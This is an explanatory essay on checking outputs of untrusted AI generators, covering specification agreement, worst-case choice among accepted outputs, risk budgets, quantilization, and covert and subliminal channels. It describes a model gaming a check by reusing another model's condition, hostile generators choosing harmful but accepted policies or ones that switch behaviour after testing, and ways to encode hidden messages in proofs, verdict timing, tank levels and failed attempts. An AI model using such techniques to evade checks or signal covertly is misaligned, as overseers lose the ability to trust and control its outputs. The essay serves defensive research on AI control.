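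Some of this disagreement comes from the design. Maji told one model to follow the wording literally and the other to infer what the doctors intended, so they might reasonably disagree about a phrase such as "adults" or "normal blood pressure". The models were also far from the best available in late 2026. The experiment is more useful as a warning that agreement can be misleading. In an earlier version, Dafny accepted the program at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, but the models agreed because Maji had given both the same list of facts extracted from the text and neither had read the original. In one later case, a model passed the test by having its program call the other model's condition instead of working out its own.

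Maji could detect that shortcut by inspecting the program, but shared misunderstandings are harder to detect. Two copies of one model are likely to misread a sentence in the same way, and two misaligned copies might agree on a faulty version without communicating, as Christiano's critics feared his genies would. Two versions can also be provably equivalent but useless if both contain a contradiction, because no program could meet either. Sosso and colleagues found that CLEVER's scoring, which requires a proof of equivalence, accepts such pairs.

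The method also rejects good specifications when the request has more than one reasonable reading. Sosso and colleagues found 13 such problems in CLEVER. Asking Claude to write several versions of a specification rarely helped. It wrote 290 versions for the 105 problems where its previous attempt had not matched the official specification, and only 15 matched.

### Nobody has a library for harm

Each of these defences is much weaker when the property to be checked is that an AI acting in the world does no harm, which is the property people care about most. People can write a rule against harm in a file that the generator cannot change, but they would first have to define harm formally, and no library like Mathlib supplies a definition. Mathematicians trust the definition of a prime number partly because it leads to the theorems they expect. There are few such theorems for testing a definition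 of harm, so a faulty one could go unnoticed for a long time.

Accident reports and court cases would provide some known bad outcomes to test a definition against. A definition that permitted any of them would be wrong. But these records mostly describe what people and ordinary machines have done, and a powerful generator might find plans that injure people in ways nobody has recorded.

Independent restatement would produce disagreements that no proof can resolve. A surgeon injures a patient to cure a disease, and a policy that closes a polluting factory improves some people's health but puts others out of work. Two careful authors could reach different verdicts on these cases without either being mistaken, because they weigh the interests differently. Even Maji's models, which only had to compare numbers with limits stated in a document, often disagreed.

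In practice, designers replace "harm" with narrower properties they can define and test, such as a maximum dose or a minimum distance between vehicles. An expert can read such a rule in a few minutes and try it on known accidents. The proof covers only the injuries the rule describes, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable before the generator's policy runs.

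## What can the generator choose among outputs that pass?

Even if the checker is sound and the specification means exactly what its authors intended, a generator can still do harm, because many outputs may meet the specification and the generator decides which one to submit. The *accepted set* for a task is every output the checker would accept, given a suitable certificate. This set has only one member for Christiano's question about prime factors, but it has many for a water tank policy.

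### An almost empty tank

In the earlier tank example, the next level is *x* + *u* − *d*, where the inflow *u* is between 0 and 1 and the households' draw *d* is between 0 and 0.5. The specification requires the level to stay between 0 and 10. The generator proposed a policy that fills the tank and then holds it above 8.5. It could instead have proposed a policy that sets *u* = 0.5 when *x* is below 1 and *u* = 0 otherwise. The proof again has two cases.

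1. *The level is below 1.* The next level is *x* + 0.5 − *d*. This is at least 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and it is always less than 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
2. *The level is between 1 and 10.* The next level is *x* − *d*, which is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and at most 10.

The level never leaves the range, so the checker accepts. If the tank starts full and the households draw 0.5 at every step, the level under the new policy falls to 0.5, or 5% of capacity, after 19 steps and stays there, while the original policy keeps it between 9 and 9.5. If a fire then raises the draw to 1.5, the tank runs dry at the next step under the new policy but lasts at least 17 steps under the original. Neither proof covers a draw of 1.5, but the households would still prefer the fuller tank.

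To stay in range whatever the draw, a policy must keep *x* + *u* at least 0.5 and at most 10. When the level is between 0.5 and 9, every inflow that the pump can deliver meets both conditions, so the generator can choose any of them over 85% of the range.

If a policy can access the date, the generator can also combine the two policies, using the original until a certain date and the new one afterwards. Each step of either policy keeps the level in range, so the combination passes too. Any test before that date shows a full tank.

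The users could rule out the nearly empty tank by tightening the specification to require that the level stay between 5 and 10 if it starts in that range. But the generator can set *u* = 0.5 below a level of 6 and *u* = 0 otherwise, which passes and leaves the tank at 5.5 under the highest draw. The original policy also passes, but under the highest draw it turns the pump fully on at one step and off at the next, which may wear it out. A limit on switching would exclude that policy but would not cover when the pump uses electricity or how much water it takes from the river. Each new rule removes some bad policies, but people can write rules only for problems they have thought of.

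### Why the worst member matters

Let *A* be the accepted set, and let *V*(*y*) measure how good an output *y* is for the user, including everything that the specification leaves out. With a hostile generator, the user can count on no more than

the minimum of *V*(*y*) over all *y* in *A*.

A hostile generator that can find the worst policy that the checker accepts will submit it, however rare it is. If 999,999 of a million accepted policies are excellent, a policy picked at random will almost certainly be excellent, but a hostile generator can pick the one that isn't. Many misaligned generators would be indifferent to the user rather than hostile, and would pick whatever served their own goals. The result may be much better for the user than the worst case, but a user who doesn't know the generator's goals can't rely on that.

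Economists study a similar problem, in which a "principal" such as a regulator decides which proposals to accept from an "agent" such as a company. According to *Screening for Choice Sets* (2026), the standard model comes from Armstrong and Vickers (2010). In that model, the principal sets an acceptance rule and the agent chooses among the available projects that meet it. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the field back to Holmström, who showed in the 1970s that the agent should have more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

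In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) consider an agent that draws a known number of candidates at random and proposes one to a principal. They prove that, however misaligned the agent is, the principal can secure at least half the expected value of searching alone by rejecting everything below a suitable threshold. For example, if there are ten candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to the principal, a principal who saw all ten would get 0.91 on average. An agent that always proposed the worst candidate would deliver 0.09 on average. If the principal rejects anything below 0.8, an agent that proposes the worst candidate it can get accepted delivers 0.78 on average. This average includes the 11% of cases in which no candidate passes and the principal gets 0.

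The threshold works because the principal can measure what a proposal is worth, which guarantees a minimum value for every proposal that passes. A safety specification sets minimum requirements only for the properties it mentions, so the theorem does not protect the rest. The agent in the model also wants its proposal accepted, whereas a hostile generator may be content to submit nothing.

### Spending a risk budget

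Some specifications limit the probability of failure, as the probabilistic certificates do. Suppose each run of a policy may fail with a probability of at most 0.1%. The chance that 1,000 independent runs all succeed can then be as low as 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, which leaves up to a 63% chance of at least one failure. An honest generator has no reason to produce a policy that fails more often than necessary, but a hostile one can choose a policy that fails with the full 0.1% probability on every run.

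The generator can also choose which kind of failure its policy risks. The bound counts a small overflow and a burst dam equally, so the whole allowed probability of failure can go to the worst failure available. The generator can also choose when the failure happens. Suppose the world model gives a certain pattern of storm readings a 0.1% chance of appearing in any run. A policy that opens every valve when it sees this pattern, but works perfectly at all other times, meets the bound. A test of a thousand simulated runs would have a 37% chance of missing the fault.

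If 1,000 towns use this policy and the same storm reaches all of them, they all fail together. The expected number of failures is one, the same as if each town had an independent 0.1% chance of failing. But independent failures would usually affect only one or two towns, while the shared storm creates a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 lose their water on the same night.

A stricter specification could limit the chance of any failure during the whole deployment to 0.1%. The simplest way is to allow each of the 1,000 runs a failure probability of one in a million. The chance that at least one run fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are linked, so it stays within 0.1%. Zhou and colleagues, who let language models draft actions for a household battery, divide the permitted error in the same way to extend a guarantee about cost from single decisions to a whole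 episode. Alternatively, the trusted side can keep a running total of risk, adding each action's risk before accepting it and handing control to the fallback when the total reaches the limit. The generator can then still choose when to take risks, but only within that limit.

Such a bound is hard to prove. A failure rate of one in a million per run requires the steep certificates that Badings and colleagues obtained only for systems with two or three variables. The deployment also needs an end date, because any fixed risk per run eventually adds up to more than the total allowed. Even with the bound, the generator can choose a policy whose entire 0.1% chance of failure is a chance of one disaster. A limit on expected harm, which multiplies the probability of each failure by its severity, would count disasters more heavily, but somebody would have to decide how severe each kind of failure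 is.

### Asking for the best output

One remedy is to give the generator no choice, and for this reason Christiano preferred problems with a single correct answer in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. When a problem has many solutions, people can narrow them to one by scoring the outputs and asking for the best, with a rule for breaking ties. The generator then has to prove that no other output scores higher, which is often much harder than proving that its own output is safe.

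The score also has to be right. Suppose the tank's users want to save electricity and ask for the smallest safe inflow at each level. The only policy that fits sets *u* = 0.5 − *x* when *x* is below 0.5, and *u* = 0 otherwise. Under the highest draw, it empties the tank and keeps it exactly empty. If they ask for the largest safe inflow instead, the only policy that fits fills the tank to the brim whenever nobody draws water, so a slightly faulty gauge could make it overflow. The generator has no freedom in either case, and both policies are worse than one an ordinary engineer would choose.

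Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this by requiring a specification that an output can satisfy completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". Once a policy meets it, pushing any measure to an extreme gains nothing. But if many policies can satisfy the specification completely, the generator can again choose among them. Demanding the best output therefore suits a mathematical question with an exact answer better than a task where the score only roughly reflects what people want.

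### Letting the trusted side choose

The generator could submit several outputs and leave the choice to a person or a trusted program. This helps only if the generator submits good ones. A generator that prefers a bad output can submit it alone or with only worse alternatives.

Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, work out how a principal can make an agent reveal its better options. Suppose project *P* is worth 1 to the agent and ½ to the principal, while project *Q* is worth 0 to the agent and 1 to the principal. The agent may have both projects available or only *P*. A principal who always approves *P* loses ½ when *Q* was available, because the agent hides *Q*. A principal who always rejects *P* loses ½ when there was nothing else. Guo and Shmaya's solution uses chance:

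- If the agent proposes only *P*, the principal approves it with probability ½.
- If the agent proposes both, the principal picks each with probability ½.

The agent expects ½ whether or not it hides *Q*, so it gains nothing by hiding it. The principal's average loss falls to ¼ in both situations. This requires the principal to reject *P* half the time even when it is the only project available, and Guo and Shmaya stress that the principal must be able to reject everything. The rule also depends on knowing what each project is worth to the agent, which nobody knows for an AI with hidden aims.

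A trusted test of quality is less ambitious. When Zhou and colleagues accepted every battery plan that passed the safety check, the plans cost 44.5% more on average than the trusted solver's. Adding a cost test reduced the excess to 0.6%, and the system still avoided 60% of the calls to the solver.

However, this test also gives the generator an allowance, because it accepts a draft that raises the expected cost of the episode by no more than 4% of the cost still to come. Suppose an episode of 24 steps would cost 100, spread evenly, and the trusted side's estimates are exact. Six drafts of four steps each can then add at most 14. If the generator gets the system to accept only one step at a time, it receives the allowance 24 times, and the limit rises to 50. The average excess of 0.6% came from a simple forecasting program that was not designed to waste money. Zhou and colleagues also trained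 a neural network to find safe but expensive drafts. Costs were higher with this network than with the forecasting program, but the excess stayed within the proven limit.

### Drawing at random

If most acceptable outputs are harmless, drawing one at random is better than letting a hostile generator choose. In 2016 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this idea into a method called *quantilization*. It starts from a base distribution over plans, such as those people would be likely to propose. It ranks the plans by a score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and draws one at random in proportion to its probability in the base distribution.

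Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* under the base distribution. Discarding the lower-ranked plans makes each remaining plan more likely, but by a factor of at most 1/*q*, so the new probability is at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost that the score overlooks, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up gives

expected cost ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

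Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans that people propose hides a disaster. If the method draws from the top 10%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 1,000, and if it draws from the top 1%, the chance is at most one in 100. A system that always takes the highest-scoring plan could choose a disastrous plan every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. It also notes that the method does badly in repeated games. If a system makes ten decisions in a row, each from the top 10%, a harmful sequence can become up to 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution.

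*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the guarantee assumes the benefits the score overlooks are limited. If they are not, a few huge hidden benefits could make the base distribution look harmless on average, even though the top-scoring fraction contained mostly hidden harms. Only imitating the base distribution would then have any guarantee. Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad scores. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score rewarded leaning forwards, and a system that maximised the score fell over. Quantilization did better at the real task than maximising the score in all three cases, but it clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task.

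If the generator is untrusted, the base distribution has to come from a trusted source, such as people or a weaker AI, and the trusted side has to make the draw. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A hostile generator that supplied the heap could make every apple rotten.

The same argument applies if a checker replaces the score. Suppose each output from a trusted source passes the checker with probability *p*, and the user keeps drawing until one passes. Any hidden harm is then at most 1/*p* times as likely as in a single draw from the source. If a quarter of the outputs pass, the risk at most quadruples. If one in a billion passes, the bound is useless, and the search would take far too long anyway. People turn to a powerful generator mainly for problems where passing outputs are this rare.

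Other methods draw on several sources, only some of which need to be safe. The algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and computes how likely each model was to produce it. If two of three models are assumed to be safe, the probability of accepting the candidate is the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. An output with a probability of 1% under every model always passes. If one model gives an output a probability of 30% and the others give it 0.01%, it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. The algorithm stops without an output after *R* failed attempts, and the chance that it returns an unsafe output is at most *R* times the average chance for the safest two models.

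The algorithm doesn't require anyone to define "unsafe" or know which models are safe. But even harmless models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long answer, and then the algorithm usually returns nothing. It also throws away a brilliant answer that only one model could have produced, since that model might be the malicious one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) limits when an agent may optimise by having it hand control to a trusted mentor whenever optimising looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's own optimising will not be the first thing to cause any given event with a simple description. The method relies on an idealised form of reasoning, and a version that a computer could run remains future work.

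### Limiting side effects

People could also restrict what an output changes beyond its task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists "avoiding side effects" among five practical research problems. A rule against side effects could exclude many harmful outputs that would otherwise pass, without describing each one.

Useful actions have side effects too. Filling the tank takes water from a river and uses electricity, so a rule against changing anything outside the tank would forbid running the pump. A rule that limits changes compared with doing nothing needs a list of the changes that count, and the generator can still cause any change missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative rules, such as requiring that an AI have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. These rules are meant to be sufficient for safety but not necessary,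 so they would also exclude many harmless and useful policies.

### Competition and testing

Customers rarely get the worst product the law allows, even from companies whose interests differ from theirs, because they compare offers, run trials and change suppliers. The same methods should work for a generator of modest ability, which may be unable to find a harmful output that passes and whose faults tend to be easy to see. Four of the six language models in the battery experiments broke no limits when they controlled the battery directly, but they cost 35 to 42% more than the solver, which a user would notice on the first bill.

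Theory gives some support to competition. Hajiaghayi and Shin describe a result in which several agents with similar sets of options compete to have their proposals chosen. As the number of agents grows, the principal does almost as well as if it could see every option. They warn that the benefit depends heavily on what the agents know and how similar their positions are.

The case is weaker for much stronger generators. After about 3,000 runs without a failure, a user can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, but only if the tests resemble real use. The tank policy that changes on a certain date would pass any number of tests run before that date. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly object to relying on tests alone, because a deceptive system might recognise features that occur only in tests. Competition could also fail, because copies of one model might not compete with each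 other, and even real competitors have a reason to improve only what users measure.

*Embedded Agency* argues that a large enough space of options is bound to contain some that work against the person searching it, and that only a powerful enough search finds them. A good record with weak generators is therefore limited evidence about strong ones.

The system's complexity matters as well as the generator's intelligence. Anyone can write the policy that leaves the tank almost empty, and a simple neural network could find expensive battery plans, but people can see what is wrong by plotting the water level or reading the bill. In a million-line policy for a national electricity grid, a modest generator would struggle to find a hidden harm that passes the checker, but people would struggle just as much to notice one that a stronger generator had found. For a policy like that, tightening the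 specification or letting the trusted side choose among passing policies protects users better than a clean test record.

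## How much can a generator communicate through accepted outputs?

When several outputs would pass, the generator's choice among them can carry a message. Suppose two tank policies are equally safe and cost the same to run. The checker would accept either because both meet the specification, and the user has no preference between them. But someone who shares a prearranged code with the generator can read its choice as "yes" or "no".

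*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the same difficulty for ordinary software. A customer gives confidential data to someone else's program, which can harm the customer by giving wrong results or by passing the data to the program's owner. Wrong results leave evidence that the customer can use to claim compensation, but a leak usually leaves none. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*.

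Blocking files and messages does not stop every leak. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in the amount. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The program can also leak data by changing how fast the computer runs, which other programs can detect. Lampson called this second path a *covert channel* because nobody intended it to carry information. He called the bill a legitimate channel, even when it carries extra data. Many later writers use "covert channel" for both. An accepted output resembles the bill because the user can't simply block it.

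Lampson's main remedy is *masking*, in which the customer determines what goes into each channel. Customers can even set their own bills, because the owner can publish the prices in advance and refuse any job with the wrong payment. If complete masking requires too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and put an upper limit on it.

### Counting the possibilities

Suppose the generator can choose among *k* outputs that the checker would accept, and a receiver sees which one it submits. The receiver can tell two messages apart with certainty only if they correspond to different outputs, so each choice can convey one of at most *k* messages, which is at most log₂ *k* bits. A choice among eight outputs therefore carries at most three bits, and ten such choices carry at most 30 bits.

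This limit holds however clever the generator is and whatever code it uses. The user doesn't have to find the code or know whether there is one. But the count has to include everything the receiver can observe, such as whether and when an output arrives.

| What the receiver observes | Possibilities | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The only correct answer, or no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Proved", "refuted" or "no answer" | 3 | 1.58 bits |
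| A success reported in any one of 600 seconds, or a failure | 601 | 9.2 bits |
| A probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Eighty yes-or-no verdicts | 2⁸⁰ | 80 bits |
| A proof of 17,374,215 lines, if one line in a thousand can take two forms | 2¹⁷³⁷⁴ | 17,374 bits |

The limit for the three verdicts assumes that nobody sees the proof. If the checker is sound, only one of "proved" and "refuted" can pass for any statement, so the generator can choose only between the right verdict and "no answer", which conveys at most one bit. An observer who didn't know whether the statement was true may learn more than one bit in total, but part of that is the answer the user asked for.

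*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which considers AI systems that only answer questions, suggests restricting their answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". It warns that more detailed answers, such as probabilities, give the AI more room for a secret message, though the user may then need fewer follow-up questions. One ten-bit answer can carry as much information as ten one-bit answers, which supports both points.

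The last row uses the length of Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a cautious assumption about how much its author could vary it. Even so, the resulting 17,374 bits are enough for about a page of text. If every line could take two forms, the proof could carry about two million characters, as many as several novels. A formal proof in fact leaves its author a choice at almost every step, in the names, the order of the lemmas and the route to each one. Counting therefore gives no reassuring limit on what a published proof of that size could communicate, though this isn't evidence that the Riemann proof contains a message.

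### An observer who guesses

A limit in bits does not directly measure the risk to a secret. An attacker trying to open a lock may need to guess the code correctly only once. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Smith therefore measures a leak by the chance that an observer's first guess is right, which he calls the secret's *vulnerability*.

Suppose that the observer's best guess at the secret is right with probability *p* before any output appears. If the observer guesses after seeing one of *k* possible outputs, the overall chance of being right is at most *k* × *p*. For each output, the probability that it appears and the observer's best guess is then right is at most *p*, because no value of the secret has a higher probability than *p*. Adding up these probabilities for all *k* outputs gives at most *k* × *p*.

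For a random four-digit code, *p* is one in 10,000. A three-way verdict raises the chance of a correct guess to at most three in 10,000, while an output with 1,000 possible forms could raise it to one in ten. Smith converts the vulnerability into bits by taking the logarithm of its reciprocal, which is called *min-entropy*. Measured this way, the leak is again at most log₂ *k* bits. Smith proves that it is exactly log₂ *k* if all values of the secret are equally likely and the secret alone determines the output.

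The usual measure, Shannon entropy, takes an average, and Smith shows how an average can mislead. Take a random secret of 16 bits and two programs:

- The first program always publishes the last three bits.
- The second publishes the entire secret if its last three bits are all 0, and otherwise publishes the number 1.

An observer of the first program guesses the secret with a probability of one in 8,192, and an observer of the second with a probability of one in eight. A code that works one time in eight might be enough for a hostile generator. The average measure nevertheless ranks the second program as safer, with a leak of about 2.2 bits compared with 3 bits for the first. Min-entropy gives leaks of 3 bits for the first and 13 bits for the second. Counting outputs also ranks the second as less safe, since it has 8,193 possible outputs and the first has eight.

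Each verdict can leak at most one bit, but a series of verdicts can leak far less than this limit allows. Smith compares two ways of searching for a secret number. Asking whether a four-digit code is larger than some value can halve the possibilities each time, so 14 answers are enough to find it. Asking whether the code equals a particular value usually rules out only that value, so nearly 10,000 codes remain after 14 answers. A user who doesn't control the questions has to plan for the faster search.

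### Signals from a running policy

A policy can convey information both when the generator submits it and through its later behavior. The water tank from the earlier examples stays in range if it holds between 0.5 and 10 before each draw, so a safe policy can fill it to the same mark each time. A mark of 2.5 leaves the level between 2 and 2.5 after the draw, while a mark of 3.5 leaves it between 3 and 3.5. The generator can choose among eight such marks, from 2.5 to 9.5, and anyone who can read the gauge can tell which one it chose once the level has settled.

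A generator that chooses one mark permanently can send three bits. If the policy can choose a new mark every day, and the tank has time to reach it, the limit becomes three bits a day, or 1,095 a year. The daily signals can also contain information the generator didn't have when it wrote the policy, such as how much water the households have been using. A proof that the level stays in range doesn't limit how often the policy can signal or what the signals can reveal.

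Lampson's masking works well here. The user sets the mark, and the specification requires the policy to fill the tank to it. But then an honest policy can't choose to fill the tank when electricity is cheap. Small departures from the mark could still carry information. Lampson points out that a suitable code can send information reliably through any nonzero effect on the system, however small, although the rate may be very low. The user can reduce that rate further by limiting who sees exact readings and how often.

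### Why a valid output can still carry a message

Cryptographers met this problem in arms control. ScienceBlogs (2018) retells an account by Gus Simmons, who worked at the American company Sandia in the 1970s. The United States planned to move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so the Soviet Union would not know which silos to attack. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile" to show there were no more than 100 missiles. A cryptographic module built by the Soviets would add a checksum to prove the report was genuine.

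The experts had already approved the design when Simmons noticed that the Soviet module could put extra information in the checksum. Ten bits can identify any of 1,000 silos, so a few extra bits in each report could have revealed where the missiles were. The National Security Agency thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributes to its cost. He wrote his account 20 years after the discovery, and a ScienceBlogs reader doubts that he remembered the treaty correctly.

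Simmons published the general problem in 1983 as a story about two prisoners. They may exchange messages if the warden can read every word, and each message carries proof of who sent it so that the warden can't forge one. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) shows how they can still communicate secretly, using a message that has two valid encrypted forms. Both forms decrypt to the same harmless sentence, so the warden concludes that the message hides nothing. Simmons grants that this is technically true, but the prisoner's choice of form conveys an extra bit. Simmons called such a path a *subliminal channel*.

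The warden's test is a sound checker, because it passes only genuine messages with the agreed content. A stricter test of genuineness would not help, since both forms are genuine. The capacity depends on the number of valid forms and can be large. In two signature schemes that Simmons examined, about a third of the bits in a signed message carried the message, a third authenticated it, and the remaining third had no function. A sender could use that last third to transmit as much in secret as in the open.

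For an outsider, detecting the hidden message would be as hard as breaking the signature scheme. Inspecting accepted outputs for suspicious patterns is therefore a weak defence against a capable sender. Reducing the number of valid forms works even if nobody can tell whether an output contains a message.

### Four ways to close the channel

The graph-colouring puzzle is small enough to show the main defences side by side. If the graph is all in one piece and has a valid red-and-green colouring, it has exactly two, because the only possible change is to swap the colours throughout. If it is in 20 separate pieces, each piece can be swapped independently. That makes 2²⁰ valid colourings, so the generator's choice could carry 20 bits. The user can remove all 20 in any of these ways:

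- check the colouring, discard it, and tell people only that one exists
- number the dots and require the first dot in each piece to be red, which leaves one valid colouring
- have a trusted program colour the graph again from scratch
- have a trusted program toss a coin for each piece and swap its colours if the coin lands heads.

The generator can still communicate one bit by failing on purpose. All four methods prevent any other communication with almost no overhead, but the overhead becomes much larger for harder problems.

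### Keeping the proof private

Discarding a certificate prevents the public from checking it. If Alpöge had released only the word "proved", Sutherland and Rubinstein could not have repeated the checks. Mathematicians would have had to trust whoever ran the kernels, and could not have learned from the argument. Several independent groups could each check a proof in isolation and release only a verdict, but every group would have to keep people from reading the proof.

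The verdict also has to arrive at a fixed time, as in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. If Christiano's filter reported as soon as it had checked a proof, a receiver with an ordinary watch could learn up to 9.2 bits in ten minutes instead of one bit. The drawback of a fixed delay is that easy questions take as long as hard ones. The filter also couldn't return useful error messages, since their wording depends on what the generator submitted.

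When the generator produces a policy, this defence covers only the safety proof. The user can delete the proof after checking it, but the policy has to run, and people will see what it does.

### Demanding the only right answer

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano preferred questions with one verifiably correct answer, which limit what the generator can communicate. When only one answer can pass, *k* is 1, so an accepted answer carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The generator can still choose to fail, which brings the total to one bit. A commenter on his second post described the aim as "taking away all degrees of freedom besides correctness".

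When a problem has several valid answers, the user has to define a rule that picks out one of them as the *canonical* answer. For a theorem, the rule could require the shortest proof, with ties broken alphabetically. The checker would then need evidence that no earlier proof exists. Some commenters pointed out that a program could in principle test every shorter string of symbols. But even a proof of 100 binary symbols has about 10³⁰ shorter strings, and one commenter put the practical limit at about 2⁷⁰, or 10²¹. Christiano thought that a hundred clever people might prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but very much doubted that they could prove they had found the shortest proof.

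His own scheme, with its many genies and random conditions, did not require evidence that the final answer was unique, so the information limit depended on the genies' honesty. In the earlier example, ten conditions that each halve the number of proofs reduce 1,000 proofs to about one. But if the genies pretend to fail whenever there are more than four conditions, the owner stops at four. About 60 proofs then remain, so the last genie's choice can carry about six bits. A long theorem could have so many valid proofs that the last genie could encode a message as long as a written letter in its choice.

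With less work, the user could remove part of the generator's freedom by requiring standard names, a standard layout and a fixed order for parts that do not depend on each other. A trusted program can rewrite the proof to follow these rules, and the kernel can then check the new version. The generator still chooses everything the rules leave open, above all the argument.

### Producing the proof again

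If a trusted program finds a proof using only the theorem's statement, and that proof is the one published, it contains nothing from the generator. Researchers obtained a second proof for the Pythagorean triples problem with a different solver. But people mostly use powerful generators for theorems that their trusted tools can't prove.

As a compromise, the user can pass only a short hint from the generator to a trusted, deterministic program that writes the proof. If the hint names one of 64 standard methods, the program can produce at most 64 different proofs, so the published proof carries at most six bits from the generator, however long it is. A more detailed hint makes the program's work easier but raises this limit.

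Asking the generator for another proof doesn't have this effect. Sernau and colleagues' proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far shorter than the first one, which leaves less space for a message. But Claude helped to write both, so the second proof also reflects Claude's choices.

### Randomising what passes through

A trusted party can also scramble the choices instead of removing them. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes an *active* warden who alters the prisoners' messages in transit. The receiver can still confirm who sent them, but can no longer see which form the sender chose. The warden doesn't need the sender's secret key. The prison authorities need to trust only that he won't help the prisoners, and two wardens who distrust each other can share the job.

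The sender can still communicate one bit by choosing whether to break the rules and make the exchange stop. Desmedt does not count this bit as subliminal, because the warden sees the exchange stop. His method also does not cover physical signals, such as slight variations in timing, which need a separate defence.

The modern version is the *cryptographic reverse firewall*, which Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), proposed after Edward Snowden's revelations about tampered equipment. An ordinary firewall protects a computer from the network. A reverse firewall protects a user from her own computer, by re-randomising the messages that it sends and receives. It has to meet three requirements:

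- If the computer works correctly, the exchange still works.
- If the computer misbehaves, the user keeps the security that the exchange was supposed to provide.
- The computer can't leak anything through the firewall.

The firewall holds none of the user's secrets. She can place several in a row, run by different companies, and one correct firewall is enough to protect her.

Randomising the output can reduce communication below the counting limit. If a trusted coin toss decides whether to swap the colours in each piece of the graph, all 2²⁰ valid colourings are equally likely, whichever one the generator submitted. An observer who sees the result therefore learns nothing about the generator's choice. The coin tosses must be unpredictable, because a generator that knew them in advance could submit the colouring that the swaps would turn into the one it wanted.

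The colouring is easy to randomise because swapping the colours in one piece always gives another valid colouring. A long proof or a complicated policy has no such simple symmetry. A program could rename the variables in a proof at random, but the method of proof would still be visible. Choosing the water tank's mark at random would hide the policy's signals, but it would also ignore any good reason for choosing a particular level.

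Cryptography offers a more general method for proofs. A *zero-knowledge proof* is an exchange that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz note that earlier constructions supply such proofs, with reverse firewalls, for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. People could therefore, in principle, convince others that a valid Lean proof exists without showing them any of it. Ganesh, Magri and Venturi (2020), in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls for Interactive Proof Systems*, study a prover who wants to do this but doesn't trust her own computer. The recipients can be certain that the proof exists without trusting a private verdict, but they still get no explanation. For a proof with more than a million declarations, the computation would be a serious obstacle.

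### Who could receive a message?

The receiver has to see the output and know how to decode it. In Lampson's setting, the receiver is the program's owner, who planned the leak in advance. For an AI, the receiver could be someone who tampered with its training, or another copy of the same model, which might arrive at the same code without any earlier contact. A generator could also leave a message for itself if its accepted outputs later become part of its input. Lampson requires a confined program to keep no memory between uses, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting the AI after each run. These precautions do little if the AI can read its old proofs on the internet.

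A generator can communicate with an ordinary reader without a secret code, because a long proof can contain comments in plain English that the checker ignores. Removing the comments is easy and takes away the generator's most direct means of persuasion. A bare verdict is only a few bits, too short to contain a persuasive argument or a harmful program, so it is safe in that respect.

A few bits matter when the receiver lacks only one detail. One bit can tell an accomplice whether to start something they have already prepared, and ten bits would have located a missile. A random 128-bit encryption key is much safer, since an attacker who learns ten of its bits still has 2¹¹⁸ possibilities to try. But the tank policy that sends three bits a day could transmit the entire key in 43 days. The user therefore has to limit the total number of bits sent over the life of a secret, or change the secret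 before that total becomes dangerous.

These limits do not cover the effects of the answer itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an AI could steer human development through the content of its answers, even if each one is very short. A sound checker ensures that every "proved" is correct, but a generator that sometimes returns no answer when it has one can still influence which discoveries people make first.

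The user can also limit what the generator knows, since no code can reveal a secret the generator never had. Lampson's cautious customer gives a program only the data it needs. This is easy for a mathematical theorem, which requires no confidential data, but harder for a policy that runs a water supply, because the policy has to measure how much water households use.

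## What can a generator do with rejected attempts?

A generator that gets one attempt at a task can send at most one bit by failing on purpose. Real systems usually allow many attempts. AI provers often make dozens or hundreds at a single theorem, and on hard problems nearly all of them fail. A sound checker keeps the faulty attempts out of use, but outsiders may still learn something from them, the generator may learn something about the checker, and training may change the generator in response. The people who asked for an answer also have to go without one.

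### What outsiders can learn

Suppose the generator may make up to 1,000 attempts, and outsiders can see only how many it took to get its first success. It can send the number 612 by submitting 611 faulty proofs and then a valid one. With 1,000 possible numbers, this message carries about 10 bits. If outsiders see the verdict on every attempt, and the generator can continue after a success, it can choose whether each of the 1,000 attempts passes or fails. It can then send up to 1,000 bits, enough for seven 128-bit encryption keys.

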